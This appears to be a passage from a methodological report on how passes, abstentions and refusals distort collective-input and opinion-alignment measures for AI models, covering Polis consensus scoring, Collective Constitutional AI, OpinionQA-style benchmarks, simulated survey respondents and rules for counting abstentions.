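Polis Community's *API Reference* includes a version of the Polis calculations rewritten by programmers outside the project. The code leaves unseen statements blank, but when moderators have removed a statement, it sets the whole column to 0, as if everyone had passed. This doesn't affect the map directly, because a column with the same value for everyone can't separate people, but it can cause errors if another step counts those zeros as votes. Small and colleagues report a bug of this kind in Polis itself, which counted removed statements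 as voted on when correcting for people with few votes. If moderators had kept 275 statements and removed 852, the position of someone who voted on 38 should have been multiplied by 2.7, but the bug would have reduced the factor to 1.1.

The rewritten code also counts any entry that isn't blank, including a pass, towards the seven votes a participant needs to be grouped (fewer if there are fewer than seven statements). Someone who passes seven times is therefore grouped, while someone who agrees six times and leaves is not. The minimum can exclude many people. In *Why is there 109 people voted but only 49 grouped?*, CIVITAS-John asked what had happened to the other 60 voters in a consultation and was told that participants need at least seven votes.

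The number of blanks also depends on when a statement is submitted. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* points out that a statement added just before the end may collect only a few votes, and suggests that organisers stop accepting statements before voting closes.

### Group-aware consensus

Once it has the groups, Polis scores each statement by how widely the groups agree with it. In each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees as

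P(agree) = (*A* + 1) / (*N* + 2),

where *A* is the number of agreements and *N* is the number of votes, including passes. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted. *Group-aware consensus* is the product of these estimates over all the groups.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the score is calculated as a product to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", since one small group united against a statement can keep its score low. But the formula uses only the number of agreements and the total number of votes, including passes, so a small group whose members all pass can keep the score just as low.

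The table compares two invented statements in a consultation with two groups of 100 voters. It leaves out the added 1 and 2, which barely matter with this many votes.

| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Score | Score without passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should cite its sources" | 80 agree, 20 pass | 70 agree, 30 pass | 0.56 | 1 |
| "The AI should use humour" | 80 agree, 20 disagree | 70 agree, 30 disagree | 0.56 | 0.56 |

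Both statements score 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, although 50 people object to humour and nobody objects to citing sources. Dropping the passes separates them, but it also gives a perfect score to a statement that a quarter of the voters didn't endorse. It would give the same score to a statement that one person in each group agreed with and everyone else passed on. (With the added 1 and 2, that statement would score 0.44.)

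In a public discussion of this problem, one Polis developer proposed that a pass should lower the score by less than a disagreement does, perhaps half as much. If each pass counts as half a vote in the total, the statement about sources scores 80/90 × 70/85 = 0.73. Another developer agreed that, of two statements with equal agreement, the one with fewer disagreements deserves more attention, but worried that users would lose track of which version of the score they were seeing. This developer suggested leaving such changes to separate analyses or designing a new measure that penalises disagreement directly.

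Half a vote is no better justified than any other fixed adjustment, since people pass for different reasons.

The score also depends on who passes. Suppose 160 people agree with a statement and 40 pass. If the passes are split evenly between two equal groups, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the 40 people who pass form their own group, the score is 1 × 0 = 0. A language community that passes often, perhaps because of how the button is translated, could therefore block statements that none of its members oppose.

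#### Passes reduce how often others see a statement

Polis doesn't choose the next statement for a participant purely at random. Small and colleagues give each statement a priority, which determines how likely it is to appear:

priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))]².

Here the probabilities are estimates for all participants together, and *N* is the number of votes so far. *E* measures how useful the statement is for placing people on the map. The last factor is 9 for a new statement and falls towards 1 as votes come in.

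In this formula, a pass reduces a statement's chance of being shown more than a disagreement does, because both lower the agreement rate but a pass also raises the pass rate. Suppose 60% of voters agree with each of two statements, while the other 40% pass on one and disagree with the other. If *E* and *N* are the same for both, the statement with passes is only 36% as likely to appear next. This saves participants from voting on confusing statements, but Polis also collects fewer votes on the statements where a developer would need more data to find out who is passing.

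### Collective Constitutional AI

The experiment by Huang and colleagues remains an unusually well-documented case of using this score to select rules for an AI model. The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which the researchers kept 275. Participants cast 38,252 votes, only about 14% of the number there would have been if everyone had voted on every retained statement. The researchers had screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

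The researchers required participants to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, to reduce duplicates and nonsense. If passes counted towards the 30, as they do towards the seven-vote minimum in the rewritten code, pressing "Pass / Unsure" 30 times was the quickest way to reach the text box. Some passes may therefore come from people who were in a hurry to add a statement.

The software found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094, which is more than the number of participants in the paper. The median score was 0.70. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

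With two groups, reaching the 0.723 cut-off requires about 85% agreement in each. If 16% of each group passed on a statement and everyone else agreed with it, the statement would score 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71 and miss the cut-off.

The scores are also less precise than three decimal places suggest. An average statement received about 139 votes, or roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller one if votes were spread evenly. The margin of error on a score near the cut-off is then about 0.11. Since the median was 0.70, many of the statements near the middle were probably included or excluded by chance.

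#### What dropping the passes could change

Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements drew the most passes, but they released the votes so that others could. To find out which principles depend on the passes, a researcher could recalculate every score using only agreements and disagreements, take the top-scoring statements until they again contain 95 ideas, and compare the two lists. It would make sense to do this first with the original groups and then with new ones, because passes also affect the map.

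If every statement had the same pass rate in each group, dropping the passes would raise all the scores by the same factor and the list would not change. The list changes only if some statements attract more passes than others. This invented example assumes the same votes in both groups:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Score with passes | Score without passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.64 | 0.89 |
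| Y | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Y makes the list and X does not when passes are counted, but X scores higher than Y when they are dropped. Ranking X higher makes sense if the main concern is opposition, because fewer than half as many people disagree with X as with Y. It would be a mistake to keep the original cut-off of 0.723 after dropping passes, because nearly every score rises and the constitution would get longer.

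#### The polarization index

Huang and colleagues also measured how divided people were over each statement:

polarization index = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|.

The index is 0 if everyone agrees and 1, its maximum, if the votes split evenly. It is also 1 if everyone passes, because the shares of agree and disagree votes are then both zero. The researchers therefore also calculated an adjusted index, which multiplies the original by the share of votes that aren't passes, so it is 0 when everyone passes.

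The adjustment only partly solves the problem. If half the voters agree and half pass, the adjusted index is 0.25, even though nobody disagreed. One way to avoid this is to use twice the smaller of the agree and disagree shares, which is above zero only if people voted on both sides.

| Agree | Disagree | Pass | Index | Adjusted index | Twice the smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
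| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The median was 0.25 for the original index and 0.23 for the adjusted one. The small difference suggests that very roughly one in ten votes on a typical statement was a pass. It also supports the researchers' conclusion that people mostly agreed, but it gives no information about the statements with unusually many passes.

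### Rankings and ratings instead of votes

Some later consultations, such as OpenAI's collective alignment study, have no pass button. Participants in that study ranked four responses to each prompt, once for themselves and once for the world as a whole. They could also declare ties, mark any response as unacceptable and rate how important the question was.

These extra answers separate several things that a pass would hide. One prompt in the released data asked whether people should stop eating beef, and 14 participants assessed the responses. Eleven of them put the same two responses in the bottom half of their personal ranking: one that told people to stop, and one that defended beef as part of their heritage. But nine people marked the response telling them to stop as unacceptable and only four marked the defence of beef that way, a difference that the rankings alone would mostly have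 hidden.

Participants may also rate a question as unimportant and still care how it is answered. One said that a wrong answer to the beef question would do no meaningful harm, yet marked two of the responses as unacceptable. Another marked all four as unacceptable but ranked them anyway, explaining that "we all deserve good things". This participant may have objected to every response or misunderstood the task, but either way the ranking is weak evidence of what they want from a chatbot.

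Non-answers can also arise later in such a process. Participants reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, so someone who stopped after five had a quarter of the influence of someone who completed 20, unless the analyst corrected for it. After drafting changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's researchers used an AI model to judge whether participants' written explanations supported each change, opposed it or did not comment on it. If 20 explanations support a change, 5 oppose it and 75 don't mention it, support is 80% of the explanations that take a side or 20% of all explanations, which is the same choice of denominator as with passes. But nobody had asked those 75 people about the change, so they had not declined to answer.

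Hitzig and colleagues used ratings to produce the CoVal criteria. For each prompt, participants saw six criteria for a good response and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own. To score a response, the researchers add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. The weight of a criterion is

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

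People who never saw a criterion don't affect its average rating, as with blanks on Polis, but they do affect the second factor. A criterion with an average rating of 5 from 16 people has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10, and that nobody else had the chance to rate, has the same weight, 10 × 1 = 10.

An average rating near zero can reflect disagreement or indifference. If ten people rate a criterion 8 and ten rate it −8, the average is 0, the same as if all 20 had chosen 0 because they didn't care. The full version of CoVal includes the individual ratings, so a developer can tell these cases apart. The shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, so it would probably leave out the criterion in both cases.

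### Predicting the missing votes

When a consultation has thousands of statements, nobody can vote on all of them, so some platforms use a model to predict the missing votes. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested a range of these models on 14 consultations. Four of the datasets were new, with about a million votes from nearly 90,000 participants.

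The researchers discarded neutral votes because one of the platforms, Remesh, doesn't have them. Their table therefore contains only support, opposition and blanks, and the model fills every blank with support or opposition. Someone who considered a statement and chose the neutral option gets a predicted opinion, just like someone who never saw it. This is the earlier problem of imputation producing opinions that people never gave, except that here it also replaces an answer the person did give.

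Even for votes that really are missing, a model can predict most individual votes correctly and still misrepresent the group if its errors mostly go in one direction. In an example from the paper, 75% of the predictions are right, but approval of a popular proposal falls from 80% to 40%. In the tests, a model's accuracy was almost unrelated to how well it preserved approval rates.

Lequeu and colleagues also calculated, for each proposal, the largest error in any demographic group's approval rate. This error averaged 21.7 points for even the best model. An error that large could easily decide whether a statement passes a consensus threshold. If two groups each approve of a statement at 85% and the model estimates one group's approval at 63%, the product of the two rates falls from 0.72 to 0.54.

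Part of the 21.7 points may be noise. The figure comes from three consultations, two of which had only about six votes per proposal, and the researchers held back 15% of the votes for testing. With so few votes in each group, one wrong prediction can look like a large error in the approval rate.

The test also can't show how well the models predict the views of people who passed, because the researchers could check predictions only against votes for or against.

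### Fair representation when most votes are missing

Choosing the statements with the most support can leave a large minority unrepresented. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, a list of the most popular ones may come entirely from the first set. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) studies how to avoid this when each person votes on only a few statements. In the Taiwanese consultation on ride-sharing, for example, participants voted on about 5% of the statements.

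They use a standard called *justified representation*. If a developer is choosing 5 statements and there are 100 participants, then for any 20 people who all agree with some statement, the final list must include a statement that at least one of them agrees with.

Meeting this standard requires knowing which statements the same people support, as well as how popular each statement is. Suppose half the participants agree only with statement 1, the other half agree with both 2 and 3, and the list has room for two. All three statements have 50% support, but the list has to include statement 1, because otherwise half the participants would have no statement they agree with. To discover this, the platform needs people who have voted on more than one of the three. Few people will have done so when most votes are missing. If people vote on a random 14% of statements, only about 2% of them will have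 voted on any given pair, which is about 20 people in a consultation the size of Huang and colleagues'.

Halpern and colleagues prove that this makes it impractical to decide in advance which statements each person will see. In the worst case, and for some list lengths, the number of participants needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements would then require about 2,000 times as many people.

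Adapting to earlier votes is much more efficient. The adaptive method starts with any list of statements and shows it to new participants along with some other statements. Each participant's score is 1 if they agree with one statement on the list, plus 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on, so a statement that unrepresented people agree with adds more. The method swaps in statements that raise the average score and stops when no addition would help much. The number of participants it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

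In simulations based on 13 Polis consultations, each participant voted on 20 statements. The most efficient version of the method met a strict test of fair representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the most popular statements met it in 62%, even with access to every vote. But most of the real votes were missing and the simulations used predictions in their place, so these results apply to partly simulated electorates.

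The standard also has no separate category for passes, since a person either approves of a statement or doesn't. If 20 people pass on every statement, they share no statement they approve of, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. That is reasonable if they have no view, but not if they object to every statement or couldn't understand the statements.

#### How stable the Polis ranking is

In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues tested whether group-aware consensus gives the same ranking when votes are missing. They took complete data on which candidates voters approved of in the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, hid some of the votes and recalculated the scores. The ranking became noticeably less accurate when less than half the votes were visible. When they imitated the way Polis chooses statements, rankings based on few votes tended to correlate negatively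 with the true ranking. The median public Polis dataset contains only 15.5% of the possible votes.

Some proposed measures don't depend on a single set of groups. To score a statement, one of them uses each of the other statements in turn to divide people into those who approve of that other statement and those who don't. For each division, it records the lower of the two groups' approval rates for the statement being scored, then averages these rates. The resulting ranking stayed much closer to the true one when votes were missing.

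Blair and colleagues think the Polis score fails because it relies on one unreliable grouping, but their test may exaggerate the problem, because the failure could come largely from the Polis rule that removes people with fewer than seven votes. They applied this rule to elections that had only 16 candidates in 2002 and 12 in 2007. If 15% of the votes are visible at random, the rule would leave about 15 of the 2,597 voters in 2002 and about 2 of the 2,836 in 2007. In a consultation with 275 statements, someone who votes on 15% of them casts about 41 votes, well above the minimum.

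The proposed measures don't solve the problem of passes either. Blair and colleagues treat a skipped statement as a missing vote and assume that everyone is equally likely to vote on it. If opponents of a statement are more likely to pass on it, these measures will overestimate its support, as would any calculation that drops non-answers.

### How voting bodies count abstentions

Parliaments and international organisations have long needed rules for members who don't vote yes or no. The table applies the most common rules to the vote described at the beginning, in which 35 people agreed, 25 disagreed and 40 passed. The example adds 50 hypothetical people who were entitled to vote but stayed away.

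| Rule | Effect of abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | None | Passes, 35 of 60 |
| Majority of those present | Same as voting against | Fails, 35 of 100 |
| Majority of everyone entitled to vote | Same as voting against, as is staying away | Fails, 35 of 150 |
| Majority of votes cast, with a quorum of 50 votes | Can make the vote invalid | Passes, 35 of 60 |

The United Nations General Assembly counts only votes for and against, so a resolution can pass even if many countries abstain. The Slovenian plebiscite described earlier required a majority of everyone entitled to vote, so staying at home counted as a "no".

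A *quorum* is a minimum level of participation. It prevents a handful of people from deciding for everyone, but it can also reward opponents for not voting. In the example, 60 people voted, so the quorum of 50 was met. If 15 of the 25 opponents had abstained, the proposal would have had a larger majority, 35 to 10, but it would have failed because only 45 people voted. Italian referendums to repeal laws are valid only if more than half of the electorate takes part, so opponents sometimes campaign for people to stay at home. Some bodies avoid this problem by counting abstentions towards the quorum.

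Group-aware consensus most resembles a vote that requires a majority of those present, counted separately in each group. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, and people who never saw the statement count as absent. There is a good argument for treating passes this way when deciding whether to adopt a new rule, because a statement should need people's support, not just a lack of opposition.

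But members of a parliament usually know how their abstention will count and can choose accordingly. Participants can't tell from a label such as "Pass / Unsure" that pressing it will count against the statement. A developer who plans to count passes this way should tell people before they vote, because some who have no objection might then choose to agree.

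## Comparing models with people when either can decline

Developers who compare a model's survey answers with those of the public need a rule for questions that people leave unanswered and questions that the model refuses.

### How OpinionQA scores a model

Much of this work follows the approach of OpinionQA, the benchmark mentioned in the first section. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built it from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew surveys and tested nine models. They compared the probability that a model gave to each answer letter with the share of people who chose that answer.

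Their measure of the gap is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other. On a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", the four options count as 1, 2, 3 and 4. If everyone answers "a great deal" and a model always answers "a fair amount", every answer has to move one step, so the distance is 1. If the model always answers "not at all", the distance is 3. The score for a question is

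score = 1 − distance / largest possible distance,

so these two models score 0.67 and 0. The overall score is the average across questions.

A refusal has no position on such a scale, so Santurkar and colleagues left "Refused" out of the distance, rescaled the other answers to add up to 100%, and compared refusals separately. People refused 1.5% of the time on average, and the models between 1.8% and 21.2%. A model that picked at random among five letters, one of them for "Refused", would pick that one 20% of the time, so the highest rates may have little to do with declining to answer.

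The separate comparison matters because very different populations can look identical once the refusals are gone:

| | Yes | No | Refused | "Yes" after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 54 | 36 | 10 | 60% |
| Population B | 6 | 4 | 90 | 60% |

The distance between A and B is zero and the score is a perfect 1, although nine in ten people in B declined. A developer who reports only the score would miss how many people declined.

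Average refusal rates can also hide differences in which questions people and a model refuse. Suppose 2% of people refuse each of 100 questions, while a model always refuses two of them and never refuses the rest. Both averages are 2%, so the developer has to compare refusal rates question by question to see the difference.

#### Options in the middle

Some questions end with an option such as "neither" or "about the same". Santurkar and colleagues scored these options as the average of the others, so "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" count as 1, 2 and 1.5. That makes sense for a middle position, but "not sure" isn't one. A question about white people darkening their skin for a Halloween costume has four options from "always acceptable" to "never acceptable", followed by "not sure". The same rule would score "not sure" as 2.5, as if the person found the costume moderately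 acceptable.

Middle answers also keep a model from scoring very low. If 70% of people say "very good" and 30% say "very bad", a model that always answers "neither" scores 0.5. It would score 0.7 if it always answered "very good" and 0.3 if it always answered "very bad".

### The European Social Survey

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 participants in the 2023 and 2024 European Social Survey. They asked every model 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, and took its most common answer to each question. A model's score depends on how close its answers are to each person's.

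The average person gave valid answers to 45.4 of the 47 questions, and the median person answered all of them. Wightman and colleagues did not model missing answers because there were so few. But the missing answers were unevenly spread across questions. 14.9% of people gave no position on the left-right scale, and 13.2% did not say how often they think women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. Every other question had less than 10% of its answers missing.

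The models' scores were on average 0.0095 higher for women than for men, but about 3.4% of all answers were missing. The earlier bias formula shows how different the missing answers would have to be to close that gap. If they were all women's and made up 3.4% of women's total, they would have to score 0.28 lower than the answers women gave (0.0095 / 0.034). That is unlikely, since the models' average scores ranged only from about 0.6 to 0.75.

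The gap between the best-matched country, Sweden, and the worst-matched, Bulgaria, was 0.09. Bulgarians may decline to answer more often than average, as 17.1% of them did on the question about top incomes mentioned earlier. Even at that rate, closing the gap would require the missing answers to score about 0.5 higher than the ones Bulgarians gave.

Ignoring the missing answers was therefore reasonable when comparing averages over dozens of questions, but it would be much riskier for the left-right question alone, where the missing 14.9% could move the share on either side by up to 15 points. A developer can safely ignore non-answers if they are rare in every group being compared, or if the missing answers would have to be implausibly different from the given ones to change the conclusion. A low rate across the whole sample doesn't guarantee either condition.

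#### Refusals by the models

Seven of the ten models declined more often than people did, although the prompt asked for a number and offered no option to decline. The table shows six of the ten models. The refusal rates seem to include other invalid answers.

| Model | Refusal rate | Average score, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 0.746 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 0.695 |
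| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.607 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 0.632 |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 0.717 |

For their main analysis, Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model had refused in all 20 attempts. These included the left-right and harassment questions, and four of the eight were among those that people most often left unanswered. Dropping them keeps the questions the same for all the models, but it removes some of the questions that both models and people declined most often. It also lowered the scores of six models by roughly 2 to 3 points out of 100, which is more than the gap between men and women.

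A question was kept if every model answered it at least once. A model that refused 19 times and answered once would therefore count as having an answer, much like a person who answers only after an interviewer presses them.

The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from any person's answer. Wightman and colleagues checked whether a preference for middle or extreme answers explained their results. They concluded that it could account for part of the pattern, especially for these two models, but not for the main findings.

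### Comparisons across countries

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) applied the OpinionQA score to 144 World Values Survey questions asked in 66 countries. They divided the number of people who chose each option by the number who chose any option. Unless "don't know" counts as an option, this calculation leaves out anyone who said it, and a model has no way to predict that many people will decline. In a country where critics of the government tend to stay silent, the score then compares the model with a group that underrepresents those critics.

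GlobalOpinionQA, a 2023 benchmark, had already extended the OpinionQA approach beyond the US. According to Liu and colleagues, the study that introduced it found that asking Claude questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. The dataset contains percentages rather than individual answers, so researchers can use it to study non-answers only if the percentages include them.

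### Simulated respondents

Some researchers go further and use models as stand-ins for survey participants. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested how well 45 models predict the answers of groups of people, using 20 datasets that include OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and the European Social Survey. In its simplest form, their score is

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / distance of an equal guess),

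where an equal guess gives every option the same share. The distance is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than the equal guess. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree, but worsened them on questions where people are divided.

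This distance doesn't require the options to be in any order, so "don't know" can count as one of them. Including it can change the score a lot. Suppose that 50% of people say yes, 20% say no and 30% don't know, and a model predicts 65% yes, 35% no and no "don't know" answers. With "don't know" removed, people split 71% to 29% and the model scores 70. With it included, the model scores −80, because the equal guess puts a third of people in that category, which is much closer to the actual 30% than the model's zero.

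*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model reproduces the spread of human opinion better when it estimates what share of people would choose each option than when it answers the question itself many times. The researchers also had a model use demographic details to predict how 16,000 people had answered 36 questions about family life. The model made all 576,000 predictions, but the researchers could match only 547,419 of them with a real answer. Many of the other 5% are probably questions that people left unanswered. In those cases the model gave an opinion where the person gave none, and a test on matched answers doesn't count that as an error.

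Models did fairly well at estimating how confusing people would find a moral scenario. A developer could use these estimates to find unclear questions before a survey starts. But people also decline out of fear or because they object to the topic, and a model that predicts confusion may not predict those refusals.

Simulating more people doesn't fix a wrong prediction. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the true share is 40% but a model's simulated answers average 60%. With about 18 or more simulated answers, the margin of error no longer includes the true share. The paper proposes testing the model on similar questions with known human answers, then limiting the number of simulated answers so that the margin stays wide enough to cover most of the human results.

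The same method could work for non-answers, with "answered" and "declined" as the two outcomes. If 15% of people decline a question but a model simulates a rate of 2%, simulating 10,000 people would give an estimate of about 2% with a margin of error of only 0.3 points, far too narrow to include the real rate.

A developer could also check whether simulated people respond to the form of a question as real people do. For example, "don't know" answers should rise sharply when the question offers that option, as they did in the 1974 courts experiment. The best test is a recent experiment whose results were not in the model's training data.

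### Indecision in language models

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models to make the choice between two kidney patients described earlier, rather than predict how people would answer. Each model judged 14 pairs of patients, 60 times per pair. When they had to pick one of the two patients, people went against the majority in 17.3% of their answers, and the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs.

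When Dickerson and colleagues added the option to flip a coin, the models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but far less than people, who chose it in about 30% of their votes in the original study. The researchers then replaced the coin with four other ways to decline: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. The models rarely chose these either, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The human data come from the version with the coin, so they don't show how often people would choose the other four.

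Sixty runs of one model are also not equivalent to 60 people. In the second kidney study, about a fifth of the people who could flip a coin never did, so a model that never flips behaves like them. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a single model may advise many users. If it always recommends a patient, none of those users will learn that many people would rather leave the choice to chance.

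The newest model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025. Newer models decline some questions about values, as the European Social Survey comparison shows, but this may be because training discourages them from giving opinions, rather than because they considered two patients and found no good reason to prefer either.

#### Training models to be undecided

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to train four smaller open models to express indecision. None of these models had chosen the coin before training. The researchers trained them on the first 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's last 10. Accuracy improved for all four models, with the largest gain in Qwen 3 14B, from 45% to 66%. The models also began to choose the coin, but in more than 60% of these cases the person had picked a patient, and the models missed over 75% of the coin flips people chose.

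The researchers conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate. These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the prompts described the two patients but not the person deciding. Suppose 30% of people flip the coin on every question, and a model learns to flip it 30% of the time. Then 70% of the model's flips will be in cases where the person picked a patient, and it will miss 70% of the flips people make, even though its overall rate matches theirs.

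A small neural network trained only on these decisions reached 66.6%, barely more than Qwen. This also suggests that the patients' details can't predict the decisions much better than that. A better test would be whether a model chooses the coin more often for the kinds of patients that leave more people undecided.

### The lower score of the model trained on public principles

Huang and colleagues also used OpinionQA to compare two models, one trained on the principles from their public consultation and the other on Anthropic's existing principles, with everything else kept the same. The public model scored 2 to 3 points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it more often refused to give opinions, probably because of principles about impartiality.

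The original OpinionQA method leaves refusals out, so they can't directly lower a model's score. A model that gives 30% to "yes", 20% to "no" and 50% to "Refused" gets the same score as one that gives 60% to "yes" and 40% to "no". In the European Social Survey comparison, which also leaves refusals out, the model that refused most had the highest score.

Huang and colleagues may have scored refusals differently, since they reused evaluation methods and code from earlier Anthropic work. If their code scored a refused question as 0 and other questions averaged 0.7, one extra refusal in every 28 questions would lower the average score by 2.5 points out of 100. If it dropped refused questions, the two models' averages would cover different questions. Dropping eight questions from the European survey changed several scores by about 2.5 points.

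Refusals could also affect results indirectly under the original method, which uses only the probabilities of the answer letters. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of starting with a sentence about not having opinions, a 1.9% chance of answering A and a 0.1% chance of answering B. The method rescales the last two to 95% and 5%, which looks like a strong preference for A even though the model was only 2% likely to choose either letter.

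The cause may also be unrelated to refusals. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model trained with human feedback, typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer. People rarely agree that much. The model's scores were 5 to 11 points lower than those of the older davinci model for every political group, even though it refused only 2% of the time, compared with 13.7% for davinci. If the public principles made answers more concentrated, scores could fall for all groups without any extra refusals.

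A shift towards middle answers could have the same effect. Suppose liberals split 90% to 10% on a question and conservatives 10% to 90%. A model that gives each side half the probability scores 0.6 with both groups, while one that always answers "neither" scores 0.5 with both.

To find out which explanation is right, a researcher would need each model's refusals and answer probabilities for every question. The researcher could then rescore both models on only the questions both answered, to see whether the difference depends on refusals. If the difference remains, the researcher could check whether the public model's answers are more concentrated or closer to the middle.

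A model with a lower score may follow the public's wishes just as well. Many participants wanted an impartial chatbot, so a model that declines to take political sides may be doing what they asked, even if its answers then look less like those of any political group. Santurkar and colleagues themselves advise against always aiming for a high score.

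## Turning non-answers into rules for AI behaviour

After a vote, a developer has to decide whether to write a rule. In the vote from the first section, 35 people agreed that an AI chatbot should correct users who say something false, 25 disagreed and 40 passed. Whether this result supports a rule depends on how the developer interprets the passes.

### Five readings of a pass

| What a pass means | Result | What has to be true of people who passed |
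|---|---|---|
| No claim on the outcome | 58% support (35 of 60) | They are content to have no say |
| Half a vote each way | 55% support (55 of 100) | They value both outcomes equally, or would split evenly |
| A vote against having any rule | 35% support (35 of 100) | They would rather have no rule than this one |
| Trust in those who answered | 58% support (about 58 of 100) | They want the other voters to decide for them |
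| A wish to leave it to the user | 35% for correcting, 25% against, 40% for user choice | They would have chosen user choice if the form had offered it |

Leaving passes out of the count hides how few people made the decision. If 3 people agreed, 2 disagreed and 95 passed, support would be 60%. People may also not realise that passing gives up their say. Interpreting a pass this way is justified if the developer told them so before the vote, or if they confirm afterwards that they can accept either outcome.

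Counting each pass as half a vote for each side can never change which side is ahead, because it adds the same amount to both. It matters only when the threshold is above one half. With 50 people agreeing, 24 disagreeing and 26 passing, support is 68% without the passes and 63% with half votes, so the statement would meet a two-thirds threshold on the first count but not on the second.

Counting an undecided answer as half a vote for each option can mislead, because undecided people often lean one way. In an invented example from McElfresh and colleagues, X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone has to choose. When people can decline, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. With half votes, Y wins 8.5 to 7.5, even though six of the seven undecided people would pick X if they had to choose, assuming the other nine voted the same way both times. To justify half votes, a developer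 would have to ask people who passed to choose anyway and find that they split about evenly.

Counting passes as opposition makes sense if having no rule is a real alternative. Here it isn't, because when a user makes a false claim, the chatbot will either correct it or not. The opposite rule, that chatbots should not correct users, would get only 25% if counted the same way, so neither rule would be adopted and the chatbot's behaviour would depend on its training. To justify counting passes as opposition, the developer would need evidence that people who passed understood this and still preferred to have no rule.

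The fourth reading gives the same 58% as the first, but it requires the stronger claim that the voters had permission to speak for everyone. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) mentions liquid democracy, a voting system in which people can delegate their vote to someone they choose. Nobody who pressed "pass" chose a representative, and the result depends on whom they would have chosen. Suppose that 35 of the 40 people who passed are over 50, and that 6 of the 20 over-50s who voted agreed, compared with 29 of the 40 younger voters. If the people who passed would have delegated to voters in their own age group, support falls to about 49%, which is no longer a majority. An option such as "let the other participants decide" would provide the missing evidence of permission.

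The last reading calls for care because it suits a developer who would rather not decide. In practice, users also can't decide whether to hear about a mistake they don't know they have made, so they would have to choose a setting in advance.

Some evidence suggests that people dislike being steered. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which sorted people's requests into categories, found that 18% of respondents rejected AI that influences users' opinions, though this category also included bias. But 49% asked for truthfulness, and correcting a false claim could count as either truthfulness or influence. As in the Moral Machine dispute, a form has to offer a third option to provide good evidence that people want it.

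### Being undecided and wanting an undecided AI

A person can be undecided about a dilemma and still have a view on what an AI should do when people are undecided about it. Someone who can't choose which of two patients should get a kidney may want an AI to recommend the one who has waited longer, leave the choice to doctors or flip a coin. Someone who isn't sure whether a chatbot should correct people probably doesn't want one that corrects some errors and ignores others at random.

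Dickerson and colleagues argue that in contested moral cases, a model should represent the whole range of reasonable judgments in a population, "including disagreement and indecision". They worry that if a model always gives the same answer, people will treat it as authoritative and find it harder to challenge. That is a good reason to tell users about the disagreement, but a model can match the public's answers without doing so. Suppose 35% of the public would choose patient A, 25% would choose patient B and 40% can't decide. A model could match that split across 100 hospitals by recommending A to 35 and B to 25, and telling the other 40 that it can't choose, but no hospital would learn how opinion is divided. Giving all 100 hospitals the same summary of public opinion would be more informative, and would not require the model to act undecided.

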